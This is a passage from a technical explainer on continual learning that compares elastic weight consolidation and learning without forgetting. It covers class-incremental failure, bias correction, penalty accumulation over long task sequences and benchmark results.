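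In these tests, EWC's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by at most 1.5 points on average, so its low scores reflect weaker learning of new tasks. Oren and Wolf took its penalty strength, $\lambda$, from an earlier paper instead of tuning it for their tests. A lower $\lambda$ might have raised EWC's average score.

EWC might also struggle with residual networks because they usually contain batch normalisation. *Recent Advances of Continual Learning in Computer Vision* (Qu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2021) describes work showing that the usual curvature estimates are ineffective in networks with batch normalisation. It also describes an estimate that takes the normalisation into account. Oren and Wolf suspect that LwF copes better because it constrains only the outputs. The teacher experiments show that batch normalisation also harms LwF, so at most it harms LwF less than EWC.

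Altering the training images raised LwF's score on five tasks by 16 points and joint training's by 13, so most of LwF's gain comes from reduced overfitting. The forgetting figures give some support to Oren and Wolf's other explanation, that altered images bring the tasks' inputs closer together. On Tiny-ImageNet, altering the images cut LwF's average loss on earlier tasks from 4.5 points to 2.1 but raised EWC's from 0.8 to 1.5. EWC does not use the new images to protect the old task, so closer inputs would not help it in the same way.

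The main limit of this defence is that every task in a sequence came from the same collection of images. Photographs of different classes in CIFAR-100 have the same size, source and style, which suits LwF. The tests show that LwF can handle many similar tasks, but they give little evidence of how it would handle a move from photographs to sketches or medical scans.

Later results on similar tasks partly agree. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a network learned CIFAR-10 in two halves. With LwF, its accuracy on the first half fell from 91.36% to 90.82%, and it reached 95.3% on the second. With EWC, it forgot more and reached only about 89% on the second. On ten Tiny-ImageNet tasks, LwF was more evenly accurate across tasks than DER++, a method that stores old examples, but less accurate overall. Oren and Wolf had found little sign of such a tradeoff between remembering and learning.

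These scores also depend heavily on giving the network the task. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) tested a variant of LwF on three benchmarks. The variant scored 93.28%, 61.40% and 65.45% when the network was given the task, and 43.14%, 16.22% and 24.18% when it had to choose among all the classes.

### Choosing between them

If a user has only a trained network and none of its original data, LwF is the natural choice. They could compute EWC's importances on the new images, but the penalty would then have the weaknesses of both methods, because it would be a local approximation measured on the wrong inputs.

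LwF also suits tasks that have separate output layers and similar images, especially when there are plenty of new images.

EWC is the better choice when the new inputs look very different from the old ones and the old data are still available for computing each weight's importance. It can do well if the old task leaves some weights unused, as in the small network. It is harder to recommend for networks with batch normalisation unless the importance estimate accounts for the normalisation.

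EWC also has an advantage when the old and new tasks share the same outputs. If a network has learned to recognise normal digits and must now recognise scrambled ones through the same ten outputs, LwF's target for a scrambled 3 is the old network's prediction, which usually conflicts with the correct label. Aljundi and colleagues had a related case with a network that predicts the next frames of driving videos. They judged LwF inapplicable and trained a separate model for each environment.

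When it is unclear whether the old and new images are similar enough for LwF, the relatedness score from Expert Gate can be used to check before training. Expert Gate used LwF if the score was above 0.85, and otherwise fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for the new task. The score requires a saved autoencoder of about 28 megabytes for each old task. It predicts whether LwF will help the new task, but Expert Gate did not test whether it also predicts how much of the old task the network will forget.

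## Can either method tell old classes from new ones?

Most of the good scores so far depend on telling the network which task each test example comes from. Otherwise, the network must also separate classes from different tasks, although it never trains on those classes together. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) gives a simple example. A network first learns to tell white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs. Protecting the first task preserves the network's ability to tell white cats from black cats, but neither task teaches it to tell a white cat from a white dog.

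A network can remember every task perfectly and still fail to tell old classes from new ones. Training normally places the boundary between two classes, such as cats and dogs, using images of both, which move it in opposite directions. In class-incremental learning, the old images are no longer available, so only the new ones move the boundary.

### A logit that nothing holds down

Suppose an old image has logits of 3 and 1 for two old classes, and the first is correct. The new task adds a third class, whose logit on this image is $b$. The network classifies the image correctly as long as $b$ stays below 3.

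| New class's logit $b$ | Probabilities over all three classes | Probabilities over the two old classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12, 0.02, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.12 |

Training on the new task tends to raise $b$. If the task has one new class, every training image has that label, so the slope of the loss with respect to the new output's bias is the new class's probability minus 1, which is always negative. Each step therefore raises the bias, which adds the same amount to the new logit for every image, including old ones. If the task has several new classes, images of one class push down the logits of the others, but raising all the new logits together still lowers the loss.

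EWC does not prevent this. It computes its importances at the end of the old task, before the new output exists, so its penalty does not cover the new output's weights. The penalty could hold the old logits at exactly 3 and 1 while $b$ rises past them. LwF's distillation loss compares probabilities over the old classes only, and these do not depend on $b$, as the last column of the table shows. The loss is also computed only on new images, so it does not use the value of $b$ on old ones.

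Some implementations do constrain the outputs for new classes. Van de Ven and colleagues gave their network all its outputs from the start, so training on the old task lowered the unseen classes' logits on old images, and the Fisher information covered those outputs' weights too. But the Fisher information shrinks as a network becomes confident. If the network gives an unseen class a probability of 0.001 on old images, the importance of that output's bias is only about 0.001, so EWC barely penalizes changes to the bias that would raise the logit again. EWC still barely beat fine-tuning on class-incremental Split MNIST.

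*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) used a version of LwF whose targets give every new class a probability of zero. This pushes down the new classes' logits on new images, where they should be high. The network learns the new classes less well and still trains on no old images.

### Must regularisation fail?

Lesort and colleagues turn this problem into a proof. Let $h$ be the features that the network computes for an old image, and let $A_i$ be the output weights of class $i$, so that the class's logit is $A_i \cdot h$. If $i$ is the correct class, the network needs

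$$A_i \cdot h > A_j \cdot h$$

for every other class $j$. A good penalty preserves this inequality when $j$ is an old class. When $j$ is a new class, training on the old task cannot check the inequality because $A_j$ does not exist yet, and training on the new task cannot check it because $h$ is no longer available.

Their numerical example has two old points, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), with frozen output weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The new task has the points (0, −2) and (−3, −2), and training finds the weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3), which separate these two points. The old point (−1, 1) now scores 1 for its own class and 4 for one of the new classes.

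The example is harsher than it needs to be, because the new weights compete only with each other and so the new points are misclassified too. The point (0, −2) scores −4 for its own class and 0 for both old ones. With a softmax over all four classes, training would have to raise the new classes' scores above the old ones' on the new points. The weights (1, −3) and (−2, −2) do this, and they also classify both old points correctly. But (1, −3) and (−4, −1) fit the new points too, and they give the old point (−1, 1) a score of 3 for a new class. The new data alone don't determine which pair is better.

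The proof shows that the penalty cannot guarantee a correct comparison between old and new classes, but the network may still get it right by luck. Its chances depend on how similar the old and new images are. In the simplest case, gradient descent makes the new output's weights a combination of the new images' features, so an old image's score for the new class is proportional to the similarity between its features and theirs. Suppose the new logit is 5 on new images, and an old image's features have the same length as theirs and a cosine similarity of $s$ to them. Then $b = 5s$, and the image with logits 3 and 1 is still classified correctly while $s$ is below 0.6. If training continues until the new logit reaches 10 on new images, the limit drops to 0.3.

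Nor does the proof cover every possible penalty. Suppose the features are fixed, the loss is squared error, and the target for a new class on an old image is zero. The old images' share of the loss for the new output weights $w$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_h (w \cdot h)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top \Big(\sum_h h h^\top\Big) w$$

The matrix in the brackets contains all the information about the old images that training needs to keep their new logits low. A penalty that stores this matrix therefore supplies the missing comparison without storing any images. Heckel's test with fixed random features, where compressed curvature succeeded and EWC failed, supports this. The claim that regularisation cannot learn to separate classes from different tasks is too broad, although it fits EWC and LwF as people use them.

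Fixed features avoid a second problem that Lesort and colleagues raise. A network trained only to tell white animals from black ones need not learn about ears or snouts. If it maps white cats and white dogs to the same features, no output layer can separate them, and training on dogs alone does not push it to learn the difference. In the extreme case, a task has a single class, so the network has nothing to discriminate and learns no useful weights for a penalty to protect.

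### From 99% to 20%

The main comparisons of EWC and LwF across settings date from 2018 to 2022 and use small networks on small images. Their absolute scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the comparisons show how much having the task label helped.

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, isolated the effect of the task label. They trained networks on Split MNIST with one output layer for all ten digits. EWC and variational continual learning, a related method that learns a probability distribution for each weight, ended up classifying only the most recent pair of digits correctly. Farquhar and Gal then kept the training the same but, at test time, switched off every output except the two for the image's own task. All the methods succeeded. The networks could still tell a 0 from a 1, but without the label they might mistake a 1 for a 7.

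Part of that success may not be due to the penalties, because Split MNIST with task labels is easy even without protection. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) got 97.70% with EWC and 98.06% with an unprotected network trained with the optimiser Adagrad instead of the more common Adam. Without task labels, EWC scored 19.80%.

Hsu and colleagues also asked whether EWC makes good use of its memory. One set of old weights and importances for their network contains about 1.14 million numbers. The same space holds about 1,100 digit images, or 4,400 if each pixel takes one byte. Replaying the 1,100 images, with half of each batch old and half new, scored 90.78% in the class-incremental test. Replaying the 4,400 scored 95.59%, and joint training scored 97.53%. For small images, a user with enough memory to store importances also has enough to store old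 images, unless a rule forbids keeping them.

Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) give the fullest comparison. The table shows final average accuracy in per cent. Replay stored 100 images per class, as did iCaRL, which combines replay, distillation and class averages. The generative classifier trains a separate image model for each class.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
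|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Replay | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 92.49 | – | – | 37.83 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.82 | – | – | 46.83 |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

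On CIFAR-100 with task labels, EWC closes 86% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, and LwF closes 99%. In the class-incremental test, EWC closes 1% of the gap and LwF closes 42%. LwF also does better than EWC in the domain-incremental tests, but replay beats both by a wide margin.

LwF's 25.57% on CIFAR-100 is the main exception to the general failure. Van de Ven and colleagues found that giving the distillation loss a smaller weight than in their earlier work helped LwF substantially on this dataset. Pretraining may also have helped. The network's convolutional layers were trained on similar photographs from CIFAR-10 and then frozen, so they may already have had the features needed to separate old classes from new ones. CIFAR-100's photographs also share a common style, which probably suited LwF here as it did in Oren and Wolf's tests. The replay figures on CIFAR-100 should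 be read with some caution too, because storing 100 images per class keeps a fifth of the training set.

Van de Ven and Tolias had found the same pattern in the class-incremental test on Split MNIST, where EWC scored 20.01%, LwF 23.85% and joint training 97.94%. They also ran ten permuted MNIST tasks in which the network had to name both the digit and the permutation, which makes 100 classes. Fine-tuning scored 17.26%, LwF 22.64%, EWC 25.04%, iCaRL 94.85% and joint training 97.59%. When the network was told the permutation, EWC rose to 94.74%, but LwF scored only 69.84%, less than fine-tuning's 81.79%. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute LwF's failure to the scrambling, which makes the new inputs unrelated to the old ones.

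Lesort and colleagues tested their argument on 30 classes from three datasets, learned in turn: handwritten digits, items of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. With task labels, EWC and two newer methods that also store no old images did much better than fine-tuning. Without labels, the three did little better than fine-tuning, while replaying 100 images per class worked well in both cases. Lesort and colleagues chose EWC's $\lambda$ in the test with labels and reused it in the test without them, which may have hurt EWC's results. But van de Ven and Tolias searched widely for $\lambda$ and still found that EWC failed. *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (McCaffary, 2021) reports that Kemker and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2018.

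### Old images and bias correction

If training included a stored copy of the old image with logits 3, 1 and 5, gradient descent would raise the 3 and lower the 5. The network gives the image's correct class, whose logit is 3, a probability of 0.12, so the loss on that image is 2.14.

Storing a few images of each old class reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the program stores 20 images of each old class, has 500 of each new one, and draws training images at random from the combined set. A new class then appears 25 times as often as an old one. On images whose features fit both classes equally well, the network learns to favour the new class by 25 to 1, which adds $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ to the new class's logit relative to the old one's.

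Bias correction removes this advantage after training. In the example, subtracting 3.2 from the new logit lowers it from 5 to 1.8, and the network classifies the old image correctly again. A common version uses a small balanced set of old and new images to fit a scale and an offset shared by all the new classes' logits, without changing the rest of the network. Similarly, in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s, raising a single bias let the network recognize almost all of them.

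The correction works only if the new logits are too high by about the same amount for every image. Suppose a new image has logits 2, 0 and 8. Subtracting anything between 2 and 6 from the third logit classifies both this image and the old one correctly. If the new image has logits 2, 0 and 3.5 instead, classifying the old image correctly requires subtracting more than 2, and classifying the new one correctly requires subtracting less than 1.5. No single offset works for both, so the features or the output weights have to change.

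Bias correction also needs some information about the old classes. With no stored images, the ratio of new to old examples is infinite, so the formula gives no finite correction. A user of plain EWC or LwF could instead shrink the output weights for the new classes until their average length matches that of the old ones. This needs no images, but it assumes that matching the lengths removes the bias toward new classes.

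### Classifying by the nearest average

Another remedy replaces the output layer at test time with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which averages the feature vectors of each class's examples and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. No class has a separately trained logit that can become inflated, and adding a class requires computing one more average.

iCaRL, which Rebuffi and colleagues proposed in 2017, builds on this idea. It works as follows.

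1. Train the network on the new images and the stored old ones together, with a distillation loss that preserves its answers for the old classes.
2. Store a few images of each new class.
3. Recompute each class's average from its stored images, using the network's current features.
4. Classify test images by the nearest average.

According to *Class-Incremental Learning on Video-Based Action Recognition by Distillation of Various Knowledge*, iCaRL averages a chosen subset of each class's examples, whereas the original classifier averaged all of them. The images still matter after training because the features change with every task, and a saved average would slowly go out of date.

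Liu and Chang report iCaRL's scores when it classifies with the ordinary output layer and with class averages. They trained on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other 50 in five or ten equal tasks, with 20 stored images per old class. With five tasks, the average accuracy after each task was 51.07% for the output layer and 58.56% for class averages. With ten tasks, it was 48.66% and 54.19%. Using class averages therefore raised accuracy by between five and eight points.

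Together, iCaRL's distillation and averages help less when more images are stored. Van de Ven and colleagues found that iCaRL clearly beat plain replay only when few images were stored. With 100 images per class on CIFAR-100, the two methods performed almost equally well.

The generative classifier in their table extends this idea by training a small image model for each class on that class's images alone. It assigns a test image to the class whose model fits it best. Training never compares classes, so it doesn't require old and new classes to be trained together. The method gets within three points of joint training on CIFAR-100, but each new class adds parameters. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a method may have to compare classes either during training, as replay does, or when classifying, as these methods do.

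### Comparisons without stored images

Liu and Chang's 2026 paper includes EWC and LwF in a test that forbids storing old images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent, measured after each task and then averaged, for the test that starts with 50 classes. LwF is adapted to the class-incremental setting, and EWC-DR is EWC with reversed logits.

| Method | 5 later tasks | 10 later tasks |
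|---|---|---|
| EWC | 32.82 | 27.02 |
| LwF | 45.93 | 27.43 |
| EWC-DR | 63.75 | 60.94 |

When the first task is large, a network can get a fairly high average accuracy while learning hardly anything afterwards. Suppose a network has 75% accuracy on the first 50 classes and then never trains again. As five more tasks bring the total to 100 classes, its accuracy over all the classes so far falls from 75% to 37.5%, and its average across the six stages is 53%. In the test with five later tasks, EWC and LwF both average less than that, and EWC-DR averages about 11 points more.

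The version with ten equal tasks of ten classes is a stricter test. After the last task, EWC scored 10.62%, about what a network would get by remembering only that task. Memory Aware Synapses scored 23.41% and EWC-DR 29.41%. Szatkowski and colleagues measured a similar 27.5% for LwF on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, though with different training. The last three scores contradict the claim that networks trained with penalties on weights or outputs learn nothing about telling apart classes from different tasks, but those networks still misclassified more than 70% of images.

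Several newer methods store no images but keep some representation of the old classes. PASS and FeTrIL save an average feature vector for each old class and use it to generate artificial features, so that the output layer can learn to distinguish old classes from new ones. With ten equal tasks and a single random seed, average accuracy was 52.2% for PASS, 52.1% for FeTrIL, 49.6% for EWC-DR and 27.3% for EWC. Liu and Chang describe EWC-DR as a competitive baseline, not as the state of the art.

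## What happens over long sequences of tasks?

When a network learns a second task, EWC has only one old solution to stay near, but a third task requires it to protect two old tasks at once. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that EWC could use a separate penalty for each earlier task or merge the penalties into one, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself quadratic. Merging them doesn't change the result, but it keeps storage at two numbers per weight, where ten separate penalties would need twenty.

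Huszár objected to where Kirkpatrick and colleagues centred the penalties. Training on task B already includes the penalty for task A, so the weights at the end of B are a compromise between the two tasks. A penalty centred on those weights therefore protects A as well as B, and keeping another penalty centred on A's own solution counts A's data twice.

### One weight, three tasks

Suppose a network has one weight $\theta$ and learns three tasks with these losses:

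$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4\,\theta^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 5)^2, \qquad L_C = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5\,(\theta - 3)^2$$

The three task losses have curvatures 4, 1 and 5, and minima at 0, 5 and 3. Training on A ends at $\theta = 0$. Training on B with $\lambda = 1$ then minimises $L_B + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4\,\theta^2$ and ends at $\theta = 1$.

For task C, Huszár uses a single penalty with centre 1 and stiffness 4 + 1 = 5. Task C pulls toward 3 with the same stiffness, so training ends at 2, as does joint training on all three losses.

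With separate penalties, A's has stiffness 4 and is centred on 0, and B's has stiffness 1 and is centred on 1. Together they equal one penalty of stiffness 5 centred on 0.2, and training ends at 1.6. The error comes from B's penalty, which pulls toward 1 although B's own minimum is at 5. The weight stopped at 1 only because A's penalty was holding it back.

| Method | Final $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Total |
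|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single penalty | 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Separate penalties | 1.6 | 5.12 | 5.78 | 4.9 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Separate penalties give task A a lower loss than joint training does, but tasks B and C a higher one. Huszár concludes that separate penalties favour tasks learned early.

He also shows how to keep a separate penalty for each task without the bias. After B, the total stiffness is 5 and the weight is at 1. A contributed stiffness 4 with centre 0, so subtracting its share puts the centre of B's penalty at (5 × 1 − 4 × 0)/1 = 5, which is B's true minimum. This version needs more storage, but if an old dataset becomes available again, the user can drop its penalty, train on it as if it were new, and compute a fresh penalty at the latest weights. The separate penalties also give a rough estimate of how much the loss on each old task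 has risen.

### The case for separate penalties

Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in *PNAS* with "The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid". Their point was reasonable, since their method had worked over several tasks in experiments and Huszár's note contained no experiments. His result is exact when every loss is quadratic, but neural network losses are not quadratic.

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, also doubted that the effect of moving the centre was clear for real networks. Three of them had helped develop EWC. They expect a network with a single penalty to remember older tasks less well, because no part of the penalty holds the weights near those tasks' own solutions. They report an experiment that shows this.

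The one-weight example shows the same weakness. Suppose training on B had gone badly and ended at 2 instead of 1. A single penalty would then be centered on 2, as if that were the right compromise, and the weight would end at 2.5 after C. Separate penalties retain A's minimum at 0 and give 1.7, which is closer to the joint optimum of 2.

Other evidence favours the single penalty. Ritter and colleagues used one in their experiments, and even their diagonal version did much better than EWC. This puzzled a NeurIPS reviewer, who considered the comparison still in debate and noted that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had answered Huszár.

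Tuning makes the dispute hard to settle by experiment. In the one-weight example, multiplying both separate penalties by 5/9 during task C moves the final weight from 1.6 to exactly 2. A search for the best $\lambda$ would find this scaling and hide the difference. Huszár himself noted that researchers who set $\lambda$ automatically may never observe the bias.

The single penalty has since become common, partly because it takes less memory and computation. Van de Ven used it to compare Fisher estimates, and Zheng and colleagues adopted it to avoid counting old data twice. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) lists both the single penalty and a separate penalty for each task as options.

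### Letting old tasks fade

Schwarz and colleagues also changed the single penalty so that old tasks gradually lose influence. Their version is online EWC. After task $i$, it updates the running total of importances:

$$F^*_i = \gamma F^*_{i-1} + F_i$$

The decay factor $\gamma$ is below 1. While training on task $i$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \gamma F^*_{i-1,j}\,(\theta_j - \theta^*_{i-1,j})^2$$

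where $j$ runs over the weights. With $\gamma = 1$ this is Huszár's penalty.

In the one-weight example with $\gamma = 0.5$, A's stiffness falls from 4 to 2 during task B, and the weight ends at 1.67. The running total is then 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, which falls to 1.5 during task C, and the weight ends at 2.69. Compared with the single penalty without decay, the loss on A rises from 8 to 14.5, while the loss on C falls from 2.5 to 0.24.

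Schwarz and colleagues argue that a network of fixed size must forget some things to learn others, and that it should do so gradually rather than all at once. Letting the stored importances decay can also help when training on an old task never converged, because they then come from a poor solution.

Online EWC requires detecting when the task changes, but not identifying which task is starting. Schwarz and colleagues point out that simple statistics, such as the rewards in a game, are often enough to detect a change. Online EWC handles a returning task like any other, and the decay removes part of the outdated record.

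Schwarz and colleagues also rescale the Fisher information so that each task gets similar protection. In reinforcement learning, the network's output is a policy, which gives a probability for each action. They say that policies that nearly always choose the same action tend to have larger Fisher values, so EWC protects those tasks more. For a classifier's output weights, the effect is reversed, because the Fisher values shrink as the network becomes more confident. In both cases, adding the unscaled Fisher values gives some tasks more influence for reasons unrelated to their importance.

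Progress & Compress uses online EWC in a system with two networks. One network, the active column, learns the new task without any penalty and can use features from the other, the knowledge base. Distillation then transfers the new skill to the knowledge base, while online EWC protects what the knowledge base already does. LwF, by contrast, uses distillation to preserve the old task. A stiff penalty therefore can't stop the active column from learning the new task, although it can still limit how much of it the knowledge base absorbs. Schwarz and colleagues tested the system on handwritten alphabets, Atari games and 3D mazes, and reported that earlier learning helped with later tasks while forgetting stayed low.

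### When stiffness is a problem

Importances are never negative, so a running sum of them without decay only grows. Suppose every task has curvature 1 for some weight. While the network learns task $k$, the penalty has stiffness $k - 1$, and training moves the weight $1/k$ of the way toward the new task's minimum. On the tenth task it moves 10% of the way, and on the hundredth it moves 1%.

This is not necessarily a fault, because the weight ends each task at the average of all the minima so far, which is where joint training would also put it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total importance levels off at 10 instead, and the weight moves about 10% of the way to the new task's minimum on every later task. But a task's influence then falls to 12% of its original strength after 20 more tasks.

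Stiffness becomes a problem when the importances overstate how much the old tasks depend on individual weights. In the earlier example with two interacting weights, the old output was $w_1 + w_2$, the old weights were $(1, 0)$ and the new task required $w_1 - w_2 = -1$. The point $(0, 1)$ solves both tasks, but with EWC's diagonal penalty, training stopped at $(1/3, 2/3)$, where the new output was −1/3. If ten old tasks had all depended on the same sum, the diagonal penalty would be ten times as stiff, and training would stop at $(5/6, 1/6)$, where the new output would be 2/3, still close to its starting value of 1. With a full Fisher matrix, training would reach $(0, 1)$ however many such tasks came before, because none of them constrains the difference between the weights.

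So a network can stop learning even when it has plenty of capacity. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' random-pattern network, by contrast, had run out of capacity. Decay helps in both cases, but it does so by weakening the protection of old tasks, including some the network could have remembered.

### Importances that go stale

A running total adds up Fisher values measured at many different settings of the weights. Schwarz and colleagues note that EWC should recompute every old task's Fisher after each new task. That would take far too much computation and would also require the old data.

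EWC's stored importance for a weight can become wrong even if the weight itself never moves. In the network that computes $osx$, the slope of the output with respect to $o$ is $sx$. With squared error and an input of 1, the importance of $o$ is $s^2$, which was 1 at the end of the old task. If a later task raises $s$ to 2, the true importance of $o$ rises to 4, but EWC still uses 1.

Confidence can have a larger effect. In the earlier model with two classes and one weight, training ended with a probability of 0.99 for the correct class, which gave an importance of 0.0099. If later tasks push the weight from 4.6 down to 2, the probability falls to 0.88 and the importance rises to 0.105. The old task is now about ten times as sensitive to this weight as EWC's stored value implies, so the next task can push the weight further with almost no penalty.

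Ritter and colleagues found that recomputing the curvature made no difference over five datasets, so it may matter little on short sequences. Zheng and colleagues say a main limitation of methods like theirs is that Fisher estimates become less accurate over longer sequences. They say estimating the Fisher with some stored old examples can reduce the problem, but this means giving up the rule against keeping old data.

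### LwF's changing teacher

LwF stores no importances, but its record of the old tasks also drifts. Suppose a network has learned dogs, foxes and cats, then wolves and bears, and must now learn to tell lions from tigers. LwF runs the lion and tiger images through the current network and records its answers for all five earlier classes. The answers for dog, fox and cat therefore come from a network that has already been changed by learning wolves and bears. The loss doesn't compare the new network with the original one, so LwF trains the network to reproduce any errors from the previous round. Huszár's single penalty similarly measures changes in the weights from the latest solution each time.

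Small errors can therefore add up. Suppose the correct class leads the other by 3 logits for an old image, and each new task cuts the lead by 10%. With two classes, the probability of the correct class starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.74 after 10 tasks and 0.59 after 20. If every round instead compared the network with the original answers and left the same 10% error, the lead would stay at 2.7 and the probability at 0.94. In practice some errors would cancel out, so the decline would usually be slower.

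Keeping the original network as a permanent teacher would prevent this drift in the targets. But each later task would also need its own teacher, so the user would have to store a network for every task. If the task is known at test time, those stored networks could make the predictions directly.

Li and Hoiem tested LwF on a sequence of new tasks by splitting VOC and the indoor scenes into three groups of classes each and adding one group at a time. LwF generally did better than fine-tuning, but it fell behind joint training on the original task as more groups were added. The sequence was short, and the network had already learned from a large and varied dataset.

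LwF can also become rigid. Li and Hoiem add up the distillation losses of all the old tasks, so with $\lambda_o = 1$ and 20 old tasks, the loss has 20 terms that penalize changes to the old tasks' outputs and one that trains the network on the new task. Dividing the sum by the number of old tasks would keep the balance constant but reduce the protection for each of them.

When the task is known and the images are similar, these problems can stay small over a long sequence, as they did in Oren and Wolf's 40 Tiny-ImageNet tasks.

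### Accuracy as the number of tasks grows

Splitting the same classes into more tasks shows how much sequence length matters, because the final problem stays the same. Liu and Chang divided CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 and 20 equal tasks and trained a network from scratch, without storing images or identifying the task. The table shows final accuracy in per cent. EWC-DR is a version of EWC that reverses the logits when calculating importance.

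| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 17.80 | 10.62 | 5.48 |
| Online EWC | 26.13 | 17.45 | 11.52 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 13.10 | 9.91 | 7.98 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 29.45 | 23.41 | 13.24 |
| EWC-DR | 46.89 | 29.41 | 18.00 |

A network that classified every image from the last task correctly and all others incorrectly would score 20% with 5 tasks, 10% with 10 and 5% with 20. Plain EWC scores close to this at every length. EWC-DR does much better, but it loses 62% of its score between 5 tasks and 20. On a 100-class version of ImageNet it falls from 54.80% to 17.17%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from 28.67% to 12.09%.

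Some of this decline comes not from accumulated errors or stiffness but from pairs of classes that the network never trains on together. When CIFAR-100 is split into 5 tasks, the network trains on both classes together for 19% of the 4,950 pairs. The share falls to 9% with 10 tasks and 4% with 20. Neither EWC nor EWC-DR can directly repair the missing comparisons between classes.

Online EWC more than doubles plain EWC's score at 20 tasks. This comparison does not test Huszár's argument, because Liu and Chang's formulas centre both penalties on the latest weights. They attribute the gain to accumulating importances with decay. Part of it could also come from a stronger total penalty, as with EWC-DR.

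Liu and Chang's tests with a large first task included a longer sequence that began with 40 classes and added 20 tasks of three classes each. The table compares accuracy on this sequence, taken from their supplement, with accuracy for 5 and 10 later tasks. The figures are again percentages averaged over the stages of training.

| Method | 5 later tasks | 10 later tasks | 20 later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
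| EWC | 32.82 | 27.02 | 19.61 |
| LwF | 45.93 | 27.43 | 20.07 |
| iCaRL, class averages | 58.56 | 54.19 | 50.51 |
| EWC-DR | 63.75 | 60.94 | 53.45 |

LwF loses 26 points as the sequence gets longer, and iCaRL loses 8. With 20 later tasks, LwF is barely ahead of EWC. A network that stopped training after the first 40 classes, with 75% accuracy on them, would average 46% over the 20-task sequence. EWC-DR, which has the best scores in the table, beats that by about 7 points, while LwF and EWC fall far below it.

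With equal splits and a single random seed, EWC-DR averaged 61.5% over 5 tasks, slightly ahead of FeTrIL's 60.4%. Over 20 tasks, EWC-DR averaged 35.3% and FeTrIL 43.2%. FeTrIL's stored class averages seem to become more useful as the number of tasks grows.

### Longer sequences with a pretrained model

The length of the task sequence matters much less when training starts from a pretrained model. Zheng and colleagues tested EWC-LoRA, which applies a single running EWC penalty to LoRA updates, on a vision model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model had to choose among all classes seen so far. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA use separate LoRA modules for each task. ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. The figures are final accuracies in per cent.

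| Method | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 87.15 | 82.99 | 74.78 | 70.15 | 64.87 | 56.17 |
| InfLoRA | 89.45 | 86.34 | 81.77 | 77.37 | 74.41 | 69.63 |
| SD-LoRA | 89.15 | 86.77 | 83.57 | 74.90 | 72.93 | 72.26 |
| EWC-LoRA | 89.98 | 87.91 | 85.46 | 76.36 | 72.86 | 70.18 |

On CIFAR-100, EWC-LoRA loses 4.5 points when the sequence grows from 5 tasks to 20, while unprotected LoRA loses 12.4. EWC-LoRA's lead over unprotected LoRA therefore grows from 2.8 points to 10.7. On ImageNet-R, that lead grows from 6.2 points to 14.0, but SD-LoRA loses only 2.6 points over the 20 tasks, while EWC-LoRA loses 6.2.

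Pretraining accounts for most of the difference from Liu and Chang's results. Over 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, a pretrained network using LoRA with no protection against forgetting scores 74.78%, while EWC-DR, trained from scratch, scores 18.00%. The two tests used different networks and training, but the 57-point gap is much larger than the gain from any better penalty in either test.

Twenty tasks is still a short sequence for a system that is meant to keep learning for years. Ritter and colleagues' 50 tasks were all scrambled versions of the same ten digits, and Oren and Wolf's 40 tasks came with task labels. Good results on either test are weak evidence that a method would work on a class-incremental sequence of the same length.

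### Choosing λ without the old data

Researchers usually choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by training on the whole sequence several times with different values and keeping the one with the best final average accuracy. This breaks the rules of continual learning, because scoring old tasks requires examples from them and rerunning the sequence requires all their training data. It also uses information from the future, since the $\lambda$ used for the first task is chosen partly by its effect on later ones, such as the twentieth.

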